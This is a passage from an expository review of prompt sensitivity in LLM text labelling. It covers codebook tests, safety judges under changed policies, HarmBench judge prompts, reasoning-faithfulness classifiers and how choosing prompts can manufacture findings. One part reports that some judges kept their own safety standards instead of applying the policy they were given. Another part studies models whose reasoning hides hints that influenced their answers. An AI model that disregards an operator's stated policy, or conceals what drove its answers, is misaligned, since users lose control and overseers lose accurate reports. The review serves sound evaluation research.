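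Examples can also pull a model away from the written definitions. When the labels of two definitions were swapped but the examples still followed the old scheme, Mistral-7B scored 0.370 on the violence data, measured against the new scheme. Relabelling the examples to match raised its score to 0.739, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.392 to 0.793. A team that revises its codebook but leaves the old examples in the prompt may therefore keep getting many of the old labels.

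### Is exchanging familiar names a fair test?

A test that asks a model to label a riot "assassination" gives it contradictory instructions, because the label's name is part of the instruction and conflicts with the written definition. A person given that codebook might reasonably suspect an error, so a model that fails the test may have followed the more sensible reading.

Leftover text in the prompt can make the contradiction worse. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on political event coding, in which a model labels what one actor did to another. After the category names were swapped, the four small open models had F1 scores between 0.06 and 0.19, depending on the prompting method. But the researchers changed only the name at the head of each codebook entry, so the instructions still used the original names, for example in a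 rule that "protest to request" counts as a protest. They warn that their result can't separate the effect of familiar names from that of the conflicting instructions. They also didn't give the altered codebook to human coders, so nobody knows how well people would have done.

The exchange test shows that a name can outweigh a definition when the two contradict each other. It is much weaker evidence about how models handle a definition that makes an ordinary concept slightly narrower or wider, which is what most codebooks contain. Mishra and colleagues likewise describe their audit as a test of whether models adopt a new pairing of labels and definitions, not whether they learn new category boundaries.

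Replacing the names with neutral codes removes the contradiction. When He and colleagues used codes such as LABEL_1, the models scored 0.519 with a detailed codebook and 0.625 when they also reasoned step by step. With the original names, their accuracy had been 0.619 and 0.642. The comparison is inexact because the two measures aren't identical and a few of the original names remained in the definitions used with the codes. With neutral codes and labelled examples but no definitions, the models scored only 0.152. So definitions can help small models considerably when the names are uninformative.

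Halterman and Keith found that Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B did worse on the violence data with neutral codes than with the original names. This doesn't prove that the models ignored the definitions, because informative names help even a classifier that applies them. When Mishra and colleagues exchanged the definitions but kept the old examples, replacing the names with neutral codes raised Mistral-7B's score on protests from 0.221 to 0.480, but on violence only from 0.370 to 0.400. The familiar names had therefore caused much of the failure on protests, while the failure on violence probably came mainly from the old examples.

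### Rules that the models overlooked

Other tests keep the category names and change a rule. Halterman and Keith added a note to a codebook entry saying that the category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and they added a sentence supporting elephants to the documents. A model should drop the label only when both the rule and the elephant are present. To pass, a model had to answer correctly with both present, with neither, and with each alone. Both models did poorly. The rule is arbitrary, but it is clear and contradicts nothing else in the prompt. The models had no trouble finding definitions, since both did well when given a definition copied from the codebook and asked for its label.

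Mistral-7B made similar errors with ordinary rules. The manifesto codebook excludes education from the category for supporting welfare, yet the model put a sentence about increasing education funding in that category. It also labelled an article a "rally" because the word appeared in the first sentence, although the event fitted the definition of a demonstration.

Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the violence codebook to see which ones helped. Mistral-7B's F1 score was 0.53 with the full codebook, 0.29 with only the label names, and 0.20 with the names and one-sentence definitions. Adding only the definitions to the names lowered the score, but also adding the clarifications, examples and reminder of the answer format raised it by 0.33. Removing only the reminder from the full codebook lowered the score to 0.42. These results come from one small model and one dataset.

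He et al. found steadier gains from more detailed codebooks. Their scheme depends on fine distinctions. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, staging one as a protest, and ending one as yielding. Average F1 rose from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.574 with short definitions, and to 0.633 with examples and rules for difficult cases. But reversing the order of the entries in the detailed codebook changed 21.2% of the labels, while accuracy stayed about the same (0.619 before and 0.625 after). The order of definitions, like the order of examples, shouldn't affect a coder who applies all of them.

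An older system did better than any of these prompts, with an F1 score of 0.824. It turns the codebook into statements such as "the source threatened the target", scores how well the text supports each one, and uses a decision tree to decide whether the action has happened or has only been promised. The rules are built into the procedure, so the model can't skip them.

### Definitions that compete with a familiar concept

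Toxicity is a harder case because most models already have a strong prior for what counts as toxic, and projects define it differently. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models on five datasets of toxic or hateful posts. Adding each dataset's own definition to the prompt raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%.

They also gave the models definitions from other datasets. Definitions limited to hate speech against groups made the models flag too few posts, by 7 and 12 percentage points, and a broad definition of toxicity in gaming made them flag too many, by 13 points. So the models did respond to the wording, but accuracy was a poor guide to whether they had the right definition. One of the borrowed hate-speech definitions gave 82.6%, slightly more than the correct one. The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide, staying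 between 85% and 91% whichever definition they received.

Definitions, examples and other additions to the prompt corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made without them, and only 20.8% of the errors made with more than 90% confidence. Some of these errors may be defensible judgments on disputed posts, because the reference labels for toxicity are subjective.

Casanova and colleagues propose a check that needs no labelled texts. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Among models labelling the same dataset, those with more similar explanations tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41. The correlation is modest and could have other causes, but the check may help a team narrow down which models to test.

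### Safety judges and changed policies

The best evidence on stronger models comes from safety testing. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 LLM judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges decided whether user requests were safe under a policy covering five topics, such as self-harm and misinformation. The standard policy allowed neutral information on these topics. One variant treated everything about self-harm as safe and everything about sex as unsafe. Another treated any mention of a listed topic as unsafe, even a request for support services.

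On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the policy variants should have changed more than 15% of the labels, but the judges changed about 5% on average. Removing the policy changed their accuracy by no more than about two points, which suggests that they had been applying a similar standard of their own. Most judges' accuracy also stayed steady when the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. These judges would look reliable by the measures in the earlier sections, but some of their stability came from giving the policy little weight.

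This seems to conflict with Weng and colleagues' finding that judges changed at least 32% of their verdicts when the policy went from strict to lenient. Weng's team changed how much evidence a violation required, while the first variant here changed which topics counted as unsafe. That difference can't fully explain the conflict, because the second variant also made the policy stricter. The texts being classified also differed, and records of what an AI agent did may contain more borderline cases than single requests.

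The judges could follow an unfamiliar policy when it didn't conflict with what they had learned. When the policy said that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges labelled over 95% of a set of sports and non-sports texts correctly. The policy was harder to apply to requests that were harmful by ordinary standards but had nothing to do with sport, and so counted as safe. Most judges still labelled these correctly, but the Claude models and two others got 15–45% wrong. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the judges that adapted most to changed policies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among those that adapted least. A judge that refuses to call harmful requests safe may be behaving as its developer intended, but this is a problem for a user who needs a different policy.

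Alloula and colleagues also removed the word "safety" and asked the judges to sort the requests into categories 1 and 2 by the same rules. The judges then altered more than twice as many labels as before when the policies changed, which supports the idea that the familiar label had kept them from following the new policies. The neutral wording improved accuracy in eight of ten comparisons across three datasets, but in one of the others accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%.

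The most useful test for a project is to keep the label's name and change its definition in a way the project might need. Suppose a phone company decides that messages about late SIM cards should go to its delivery team and no longer count as complaints. Of its 1,000 messages, 120 were complaints under the old definition, and 30 of those were about late SIM cards. A classifier that labelled every message correctly under the old definition and ignored the change would still be 97% accurate overall, but it would be wrong on all 30 messages the change affects.

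## Can the choice of prompt change a published result?

Yes, but some results are much easier to change than others. A published rate, such as the share of a model's answers that a judge labels harmful, can move by 20 percentage points or more when someone rewords the judge's prompt. A ranking of models, or a finding that one group does something more often than another, usually stays the same unless the difference is small. It can still reverse if the classifier makes different mistakes on the things being compared.

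### Twelve judge prompts for one safety benchmark

HarmBench tests whether models refuse 400 requests for harmful material. An LLM judge labels each answer harmful or not harmful, and the model's score is the share labeled harmful. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one answer to each request from six models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged all the answers under 12 prompts.

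All the prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Zhang wrote three wordings of each of four types of prompt. Half the prompts told the judge to assess each claim in the answer separately, and half asked for a single overall verdict. Within each half, some prompts gave the judge an expert persona and others didn't.

| Model tested | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest swing among wordings of one type |
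| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |

Most of the variation came from rewording prompts of the same type. The average swing across all 12 prompts was 13.4 points, and the largest swing among three wordings of one type averaged 10.8. Switching from claim-by-claim to overall judging changed the average rate by about 3 points, and adding a persona changed it by less than 2. If a developer required a harmful rate below 20% before release, DeepSeek V3 would pass under three of the 12 prompts, GLM-5 under eight and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under ten.

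The third wording was the strictest in every type. Averaged over the six models, these four prompts gave harmful rates of 16–18%, and the other eight gave 6–14%. Zhang suggests that phrases in the persona, such as "seasoned content safety specialist", made the judge stricter, but the third wordings without a persona were just as strict. One of them began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level", which hardly differs from the first wording of the same type. The cause may lie elsewhere in the prompts, or the judge may respond to differences that people wouldn't notice.

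Zhang ran each prompt once, so some of the differences in results may be noise between runs, but noise can't explain why the third wording was stricter for all four types.

#### Copyright requests cause most of the swing

Across the 12 prompts, the share of answers to copyright requests that the judge labeled harmful varied by 39.6 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment didn't vary at all because the judge never labeled an answer there harmful. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they alone would change the overall rate by about 10 points. The overall rate, averaged over the six models, varied by 12 points, so copyright probably accounts for most of the instability. Zhang points out that people could reasonably disagree about whether an answer that paraphrases protected text is harmful.

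Whether DeepSeek V3 scores 13% or 37% depends heavily on what counts as a copyright violation, and probably much less on whether the model explains how to make a weapon. A benchmark that reported copyright separately would be more stable and easier to interpret.

#### Rankings mostly hold

DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every prompt, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for the lowest. Only models with similar scores changed rank. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer than GLM-5 under the first claim-by-claim prompt with a persona (5.8% against 7.9%), but less safe under the matching prompt for an overall verdict (16.8% against 15.0%).

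Zhang compared the rankings from every two prompts with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.89, which means that two prompts disagreed on average about the order of about one of the 15 pairs of models that six models form.

Zhang also resampled the 400 requests at random 1,000 times to see how much the rankings depended on which requests were used. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places between at least two prompts in 84% of these samples. DeepSeek V3's last place was secure, but MiniMax M2's first place was less secure because it swapped with GPT-4.1 in about half of the samples.

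#### Without human labels, nobody knows which prompt is right

Zhang had no human labels for the answers, so the experiment shows that the prompts give different results but not which one is most accurate. The strict prompts might catch harm that the lenient ones miss, or they might flag harmless answers.

Nakamura and colleagues propose handling contested answers by reporting a range, counting every ambiguous text first as a no and then as a yes. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 messages, and a reviewer finds 30 messages ambiguous, including 12 of the flagged ones. Counting all 30 as no gives 88 flagged messages and counting them all as yes gives 118, so the rate lies between 8.8% and 11.8%. If every answer to a copyright request were ambiguous, a quarter of HarmBench's cases would be unsettled, and each model's score would have a range 25 points wide, about the size of DeepSeek V3's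 swing. That range would be too wide to separate most of the models.

### Three classifiers for the same reasoning

Changing a label's definition can change a published rate as much as rewording the prompt does. Safety researchers want to know whether the reasoning a model writes before answering is faithful, meaning that it reveals what influenced the answer. In a common test, they give the model a question with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, a classifier checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

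Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which one of 12 open models had followed a hint. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as a mention of what "the professor suggested", and rated 74.4% of the cases as faithful. The second used the same patterns, passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models, and rated 82.6% as faithful. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer and rated 69.7% as faithful. Young's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82% for the pattern search, not 74.4%, so the comparison between the panel and Claude is more dependable.

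These classifiers differ in more than wording. A model can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason, so the pattern search and the Claude judge apply different standards. The difference is clearest for sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion. The panel rated 97.3% of these cases faithful, and the Claude judge rated 53.9% faithful. They disagreed on 885 cases, and the panel was more lenient in 883 of them, the pattern expected from a difference in strictness.

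On hints about the grader, the panel and the Claude judge gave similar acknowledgment rates, 80.6% and 77.7%, but they disagreed on 19% of the cases. In 313 cases only the panel detected an acknowledgment, and in 230 only the Claude judge did.

Young's model rankings changed more than Zhang's did. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the panel, at 98.9%, and seventh under the Claude judge, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. An earlier study reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young's panel and Claude judge gave 94.8% and 74.8% for the same model family. The earlier study used a different prompt and a different version of the model, so readers can't tell from these figures whether the model improved. Young had no human labels either, and doesn't treat any of the classifiers as correct.

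### How wrong labels distort a comparison

Social scientists usually label texts to study how the labels relate to something else, such as an author's party or the year of publication. A more accurate classifier is not always better for this purpose, and it can reverse a conclusion that a classifier missing many cases would get right.

Suppose the phone company wants to know whether customers complain more by email than by chat. In 500 messages from each channel, people found 70 complaints among the emails and 50 among the chats, a gap of 4 percentage points. An LLM labels the same messages using three different prompts. For simplicity, none of the prompts produces false alarms, so they differ only in which complaints they miss.

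| Labels from | Complaints by email | Complaints by chat | Accuracy | Gap (email minus chat) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 70 (14.0%) | 50 (10.0%) | | +4.0 points | 0.052 |
| Prompt E | 35 (7.0%) | 25 (5.0%) | 94.0% | +2.0 | 0.18 |
| Prompt F | 60 (12.0%) | 15 (3.0%) | 95.5% | +9.0 | below 0.001 |
| Prompt G | 28 (5.6%) | 45 (9.0%) | 95.3% | −3.4 | 0.04 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two channels had the same underlying complaint rate. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

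Prompt E has the lowest accuracy but distorts the result least. It misses half the complaints in each channel, which halves the gap but keeps its direction. Prompt F misses more chat complaints than email complaints, like the classifier with email examples described earlier, and more than doubles the gap. Prompt G misses complaints buried in long emails, so the company would report that chat attracts significantly more complaints, the opposite of what the human labels suggest.

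A regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with another variable, has the same problem. Write each label as 1 for a complaint and 0 otherwise, and let the error be the classifier's label minus the human one. For a regression with one explanatory variable *x*:

estimated slope = true slope + Cov(error, *x*) / Var(*x*)

Cov(error, *x*) is the covariance, which measures whether errors rise or fall with *x*, and Var(*x*) is the variance of *x*. When *x* only distinguishes emails from chats, the last term is the average error on emails minus the average error on chats. Prompt G misses 42 of 500 emails and 5 of 500 chats, so its average errors are −8.4 and −1.0 points. The difference is −7.4 points, which turns a gap of +4.0 into −3.4. The distortion depends on how the errors are split between emails and chats, which overall accuracy does not measure.

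Even a prompt with the same recall in both groups produces errors related to *x*, because only complaints can be missed and they are more common in emails. If recall and the false alarm rate are both equal across the groups, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by recall minus the false alarm rate. This shrinks the gap towards zero but keeps its sign as long as recall is higher than the false alarm rate.

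A stricter threshold alone can make a prompt like E behave like F. If complaints in chat are shorter and milder, their scores are closer to the threshold, and raising it removes more of them than of the angry emails. Two prompts that rank the messages in the same order can therefore support different conclusions about the two channels.

#### Published evidence of reversed results

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes the same argument about the choice of model. Each model has its own pattern of errors, so choosing a model also means choosing a bias. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, tested both choices on data from finance and politics, such as news headlines about companies and descriptions of bills in the US Congress. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt changed the size, sign and statistical significance of their estimates. They conclude that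 without human labels for a sample of texts, a researcher can't tell how large the errors are or what pattern they follow.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, also found that the choice of labelling method can reverse the sign of a regression estimate. They add that a low flip rate doesn't guarantee a stable estimate, because a few changed labels can change it substantially if they fall on observations that strongly influence the regression.

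Some studies report the share of texts given a label as their finding, so rewording the prompt can change the result. Camuffo and colleagues reworded an annotation prompt about investors without meaning to change the task. Rearranging its clauses moved the annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other versions. Replacing words with synonyms moved them by about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

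### How often the conclusion is wrong

A large replication project measured how often these problems change a conclusion. It covered 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, on topics such as hate speech, misinformation and the economic ideology of party manifestos. The researchers ran 18 models with five to seven prompts per task. Some prompts came from earlier research, and others were paraphrases written by another model and checked by hand.

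They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the regression once with human labels and again with the labels from each model and prompt. They call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not.

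| Labels from | Found a difference that human labels didn't show | Missed a difference | Found the opposite difference | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk averages two error rates: one for hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and one for hypotheses where they did. It ranged from 31% for GPT-4o to 50% for the smallest Llama model, which did little better than random guessing. Even when a model found a real difference in the right direction, it often got the size wrong. GPT-4o's estimate was within 10% of the estimate from human labels in only 2.7% of such cases.

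Accurate labels made wrong conclusions less likely but did not rule them out. On one task, some classifiers had a weighted F1 score of 93% and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Like accuracy, weighted F1 gives common labels more influence, so it can be high even when a classifier makes many errors on a rare label.

#### What the 31–50% does and doesn't mean

These figures don't show that a third of published findings from LLM labels are wrong, because the researchers generated the hypotheses automatically. Fewer than half of the hypotheses compared groups recorded in the original data, such as male and female authors. The rest split texts by keyword, by length or at random. A researcher with a theory might study larger differences, which are harder to overturn.

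The count of wrong conclusions also includes many borderline cases. If human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and a model's labels give 0.04, the project records a wrong conclusion even though the two estimates may be almost identical. The researchers tested whether the two estimates differed by more than chance, and found that they did in 58–66% of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model. In the rest, which made up at least a third, the human and model estimates were statistically indistinguishable.

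The results are much less reliable near the 0.05 significance cutoff. When the human labels gave a p-value just above it, the LLM labels showed a significant difference in close to 70% of cases. Errors were also common far from the cutoff, so a very small p-value from LLM labels is not proof of a real difference.

The models are also old by current standards (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and the project tested no Claude or Gemini models. Overall risk fell with model size, but more slowly among the larger models. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk by almost 14 points, while going from 8 to 70 billion lowered it by 5. Whether the strongest models of late 2026 would do much better is unclear.

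Finally, the project treats the human labels as correct. It excluded texts the annotators disagreed on, which makes that assumption more reasonable, but real projects have to label such borderline texts too.

#### Choosing a prompt to get the answer you want

The same experiment shows how easily someone could cheat by choosing a particular model and prompt. For 94.4% of hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. With the choice limited to seven of the strongest models, someone could still create a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hide a real one in 68.1%.

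These rates partly reflect the number of combinations. With 18 models and five prompts, a dishonest researcher has 90 attempts. If each had an independent 5% chance of giving a false positive, at least one would do so 99% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.99). The real attempts aren't independent, because the models label the same texts and often agree. But the high rates mainly show that searching through many classifiers is an effective way to find a false positive. An honest researcher can therefore get one too, by trying several prompts and keeping the one with the clearest result. Readers of the paper would see only the model and prompt that were kept, both of which would look reasonable.

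The 94.4% comes from varying the model as well as the prompt. It doesn't show how far someone could get by rewording alone.

### Does the prompt matter a lot or hardly at all?

The replication project also found that the prompt accounted for about 0.1% of the variation the researchers could explain in whether a conclusion was wrong. Zhang moved a harmful rate by 24 points by changing only the prompt. These results are compatible because the first measures how well the prompt predicts wrong conclusions, and the second measures how much changing the prompt can move a rate.

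The 0.1% covers only whether the prompts included examples and whether they were detailed or brief. The analysis had no term for wording, so it made no distinction between two brief paraphrases without examples. Any effect of switching between them would fall partly under the F1 score, which accounted for 7.7% of the explained variation, and partly in the 85% of all variation that the analysis left unexplained. Wording clearly affected the labels in a separate comparison, where the best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than 10 points of weighted F1 on average.

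The outcomes also differ, because Zhang measured the level of a rate and the project recorded whether a comparison led to the right conclusion. If a stricter prompt raises every group's rate, the order of the groups may stay the same. In Zhang's data, switching between two wordings of one prompt type raised DeepSeek V3's harmful rate from 13.3% to 33.3% and GPT-4.1's from 3.2% to 5.2%. DeepSeek V3 looked less safe with both wordings, but the gap nearly tripled, from 10 points to 28. The choice of wording would therefore change a study's estimate of how much safer GPT-4.1 is, but not its conclusion about which model is safer.

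Zhang's figure is also the gap between the highest and lowest of 12 results, so one unusually strict prompt can produce most of it. A share of explained variation reflects typical differences across all the cases, and it shrinks when other things vary a lot. The replication project combined models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, 37 very different tasks and thousands of hypotheses, some with large differences between groups and some with none. Whether the human labels showed a significant difference accounted for 56.6% of the explained variation, and the task for 20.8%. Zhang kept the judge, the answers and the benchmark fixed, so only the prompt could change the score.

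Texts near the decision boundary also affect how much the choice of prompt matters. The instability on HarmBench came mostly from copyright answers whose harmfulness is disputable. Nakamura and colleagues found that labels on disputed texts change most easily when the prompt changes. The replication project had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which probably made its prompts look more interchangeable than they would be in a real project.

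A change of prompt can change a conclusion when the result is close to the significance cutoff. In the email and chat example, the human labels gave a p-value of 0.052, so changing the labels of one or two messages could decide whether the company reports a difference. If there were 200 email complaints and 50 chat complaints, prompt E would still show a clear gap in the right direction, and even prompt G, with its uneven errors, would find more complaints in emails than in chats, 80 to 45. When the difference between the groups is large, most changes in wording won't reverse the direction of the result, but they can still change its size.

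## How is prompt sensitivity measured?

To measure prompt sensitivity, a researcher labels the same texts with several equivalent prompts and counts how often the labels change. Running each prompt more than once shows how often labels change even when the prompt stays the same. Most of this needs no reference labels because it compares the classifier's outputs with each other, but the researcher does need them to find out which prompt is more accurate.

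The same classifier can look stable or fragile depending on who wrote the paraphrases, how the researchers treated unreadable answers, and which measure they reported.

### Writing the prompts and checking that they match

Barrie and colleagues provide a software package that automatically rewrites prompts with PEGASUS, a paraphrasing model. They argue that automatic rewriting makes it harder for researchers to keep only the versions that agree. The package rewords the task description but not the sentence about the answer format, so differences in answer format can't affect the labels. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) also keeps the rubric, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method the same in every version.

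However, a paraphrasing model can change a prompt's meaning. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 write five kinds of paraphrase. People then checked whether 4,452 of these made only the intended kind of change, kept the meaning and sounded natural. The paraphrases varied in quality, so the researchers built automatic filters and compared their results with the human judgments.

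| Kind of paraphrase | Share of paraphrases passing the filter that people also accepted |
| --- | --- |
| More formal style | 93% |
| Different prepositions | 89% |
| African American English | 83% |
| Synonyms | 67% |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 43% |

People also rejected paraphrases that changed more words than the instructions allowed, so some of the rejected ones may still have meant the same as the original. But the models sometimes deleted relevant content when they tried to switch between active and passive voice. An automatic filter alone is therefore unreliable for some kinds of rewording. It is easy to read all the prompts when there are only ten or twenty.

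Similar wording is also weak evidence that two prompts mean the same thing. In Weng and colleagues' strict and lenient policies, a small change in wording was enough to require different labels. A useful check is to ask a few people whether any text should get a different label under the two prompts.

Barrie and colleagues deliberately include bad paraphrases to find the point at which the labels become unstable. They raise PEGASUS's temperature from 0.1 to 5.0, which moves its output further from the original prompt until it is garbled. Only the coherent paraphrases count as equivalent prompts, so unstable labels at the highest temperatures don't show that a classifier is fragile.

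### Strictness, disagreement and noise

Suppose a classifier gives each text a score from 0 to 1. A score from one run of one prompt can be split into an overall average and four other parts:

score = average + text effect + prompt effect + text-by-prompt interaction + run-to-run noise

The text effect is how far a text scores above or below the average, regardless of the prompt. An angry complaint, for example, has a large positive text effect. The prompt effect is how much a prompt raises or lowers scores in general, so it measures the prompt's strictness. The interaction is how much a prompt changes a particular text's score beyond that general shift. The table gives invented scores for three prompts, averaged over many runs.

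| Message | Prompt J | Prompt K | Prompt L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You've charged me twice." | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| "I'm still waiting for my SIM card." | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| "Is the signal always this slow?" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Prompt K scores every message 0.10 lower than prompt J, a pure prompt effect that a lower threshold would undo. Prompt L has the same average score as J but ranks the last two messages in the opposite order, which is a pure interaction between prompt and message. J and L each flag two messages, but not the same two, and no threshold for L would make it flag the same two messages as J.

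If each score came from a single run, the gap between J and L might be noise. An interaction and a noisy run both appear as an unexpected score for one text under one prompt, so only repeated runs can distinguish them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of how large an LLM-scored benchmark needs to be, uses three runs for this reason.

The split is less clean for yes-or-no labels. K lowered every score equally, but at a threshold of 0.50 it changes only the label of the SIM card message, so an analysis of the labels would count part of this as an interaction. A logistic model, which works with log-odds, handles this better. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, prompt terms accounted for 2.7% of the variance under the ordinary model and 6.1% under the logistic one.

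#### A small prompt effect can dominate the error in a rate

The split also shows how uncertain a published rate is. If a researcher averages over *N* texts, *P* prompts and *R* runs of each prompt, the variance of the rate is:

Var(rate) = σ²(text) / *N* + σ²(prompt) / *P* + σ²(interaction) / (*N* × *P*) + σ²(noise) / (*N* × *P* × *R*)

Each σ² is the variance of one part of the score. Only the prompt term doesn't shrink as the number of texts grows. For example, a classifier that flags about 10% of messages might have variances of 0.06 for texts, 0.0004 for prompts, 0.02 for interactions and 0.01 for noise. Although the prompt variance is tiny, switching prompts typically moves the flag rate by a couple of percentage points.

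| Design | Standard error of the rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 messages, 1 prompt, 1 run | 2.2 points |
| 10,000 messages, 1 prompt, 1 run | 2.0 |
| 1,000 messages, 1 prompt, 10 runs | 2.2 |
| 1,000 messages, 5 prompts, 1 run | 1.2 |

In this example, the prompt effect is less than 0.5% of the variance of a single label but about 82% of the variance of the rate in the first design. The usual formula, which accounts only for the sampling of texts, gives a standard error of 0.9 points. In Messing's safety and political ideology data, standard errors computed this way were 53–70% too small.

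Running one prompt ten times does little to measure prompt sensitivity. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on generalizability theory, the branch of measurement theory behind this split, explains that agreement between runs generalises only to that prompt and model. It adds that interactions and noise matter when scores are used only to rank texts, while prompt effects also matter when scores are used to report a rate, because they shift every score.

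In real data, the wording can matter less than the model. Messing had three judges assess 141 answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Wording accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, but its interaction with the judge accounted for 12.4%, because a given wording affected the judges differently. Those effects mostly cancelled out across the panel, which wouldn't happen with a single judge.

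### Measuring agreement between prompts

The simplest measure is mean pairwise agreement, which is the share of texts that two prompts label the same way, averaged over every pair of prompts. The spread should be reported too, because one odd prompt can drag the average down. If four prompts agree with each other on 97% of texts and a fifth agrees with each of them on 80%, the mean is about 90%. A reader who sees only the mean could conclude that all five prompts differ moderately and miss the need to inspect the fifth.

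Raw agreement looks high when one label is rare. Suppose two prompts each flag 10 of 1,000 messages, but have no flagged messages in common. They agree on 98% of messages and on none of the complaints. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Chance disagreement here is about 2%, the same as the observed disagreement, so alpha is about 0. For two prompts, alpha nearly equals Cohen's kappa, but it also works with more than two prompts and with missing labels.

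*Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) gives an example of how instability can go unnoticed in rare labels. Three Llama models sorted 816 biomedical papers by type of contribution, and 79% of the papers belonged to one type. Li reordered the options and also asked the question in reverse ("What is NOT the main contribution"). Between 5% and 25% of labels changed overall, but about half of the correct labels in rare categories were unreliable. The reversed question is harder than a paraphrase, so these figures probably overstate the effect of rewording alone.

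#### The Prompt Stability Score

Barrie and colleagues' Prompt Stability Score is Krippendorff's alpha with runs or prompts in place of human coders. For the intra-prompt score, they run one prompt 30 times on up to 500 texts. For the inter-prompt score, they compare ten paraphrases generated at each PEGASUS temperature and run each one three times.

In tests on 12 labelling tasks with GPT-3.5, the intra-prompt score was above 0.8 for most tasks, while the inter-prompt score generally fell as the paraphrases strayed from the original. On some tasks it fell quickly even when the paraphrases were still close to the original. One of the worst tasks was guessing whom a voter supported from a profile that left out party and ideology. A newer OpenAI model was more stable on the other weak tasks but no better on that one, which makes sense if the profiles don't contain the answer.

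Barrie and colleagues advise looking into any score below 0.8, though they don't set a pass mark. How much disagreement a score of 0.8 allows depends on how common the labels are. Two prompts can disagree on 10% of messages and still reach 0.8 if half the messages are complaints, but on only 3.6% if a tenth are. The inter-prompt score is also lowered by run-to-run noise, so a score of 0.75 is much more worrying when the intra-prompt score is 0.98 than when it is 0.78.

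The test is cheap. The full experiment, with about 3.1 million labels, cost $158, and a 2% sample costing about $3 showed the same basic trends for most tasks.

#### Sensitivity and consistency

An overall score doesn't show which texts are unstable. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, measure instability for each text. They take the share *p* of prompts that give the text each label and calculate the entropy, a measure of how evenly the labels are spread:

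sensitivity = −Σ *p* ln *p* / ln *C*

*C* is the number of possible labels, so the result runs from 0, when every prompt produces the same label, to 1, when all labels appear equally often. With two possible labels, a message that seven of ten prompts label a complaint has a sensitivity of 0.88. If nine do, the sensitivity is 0.47, because the measure rises steeply when the first few prompts produce a different label.

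Their second measure, consistency, is how similar the mixtures of labels are for texts from the same category. For two texts, it is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between their label shares. With two possible labels, if nine of ten prompts label one complaint correctly and four of ten label another correctly, the complaints' consistency is 1 − (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. Measuring consistency requires reference labels to identify which texts share a category. High consistency doesn't imply accuracy, since a classifier that labels every text "other" is perfectly consistent.

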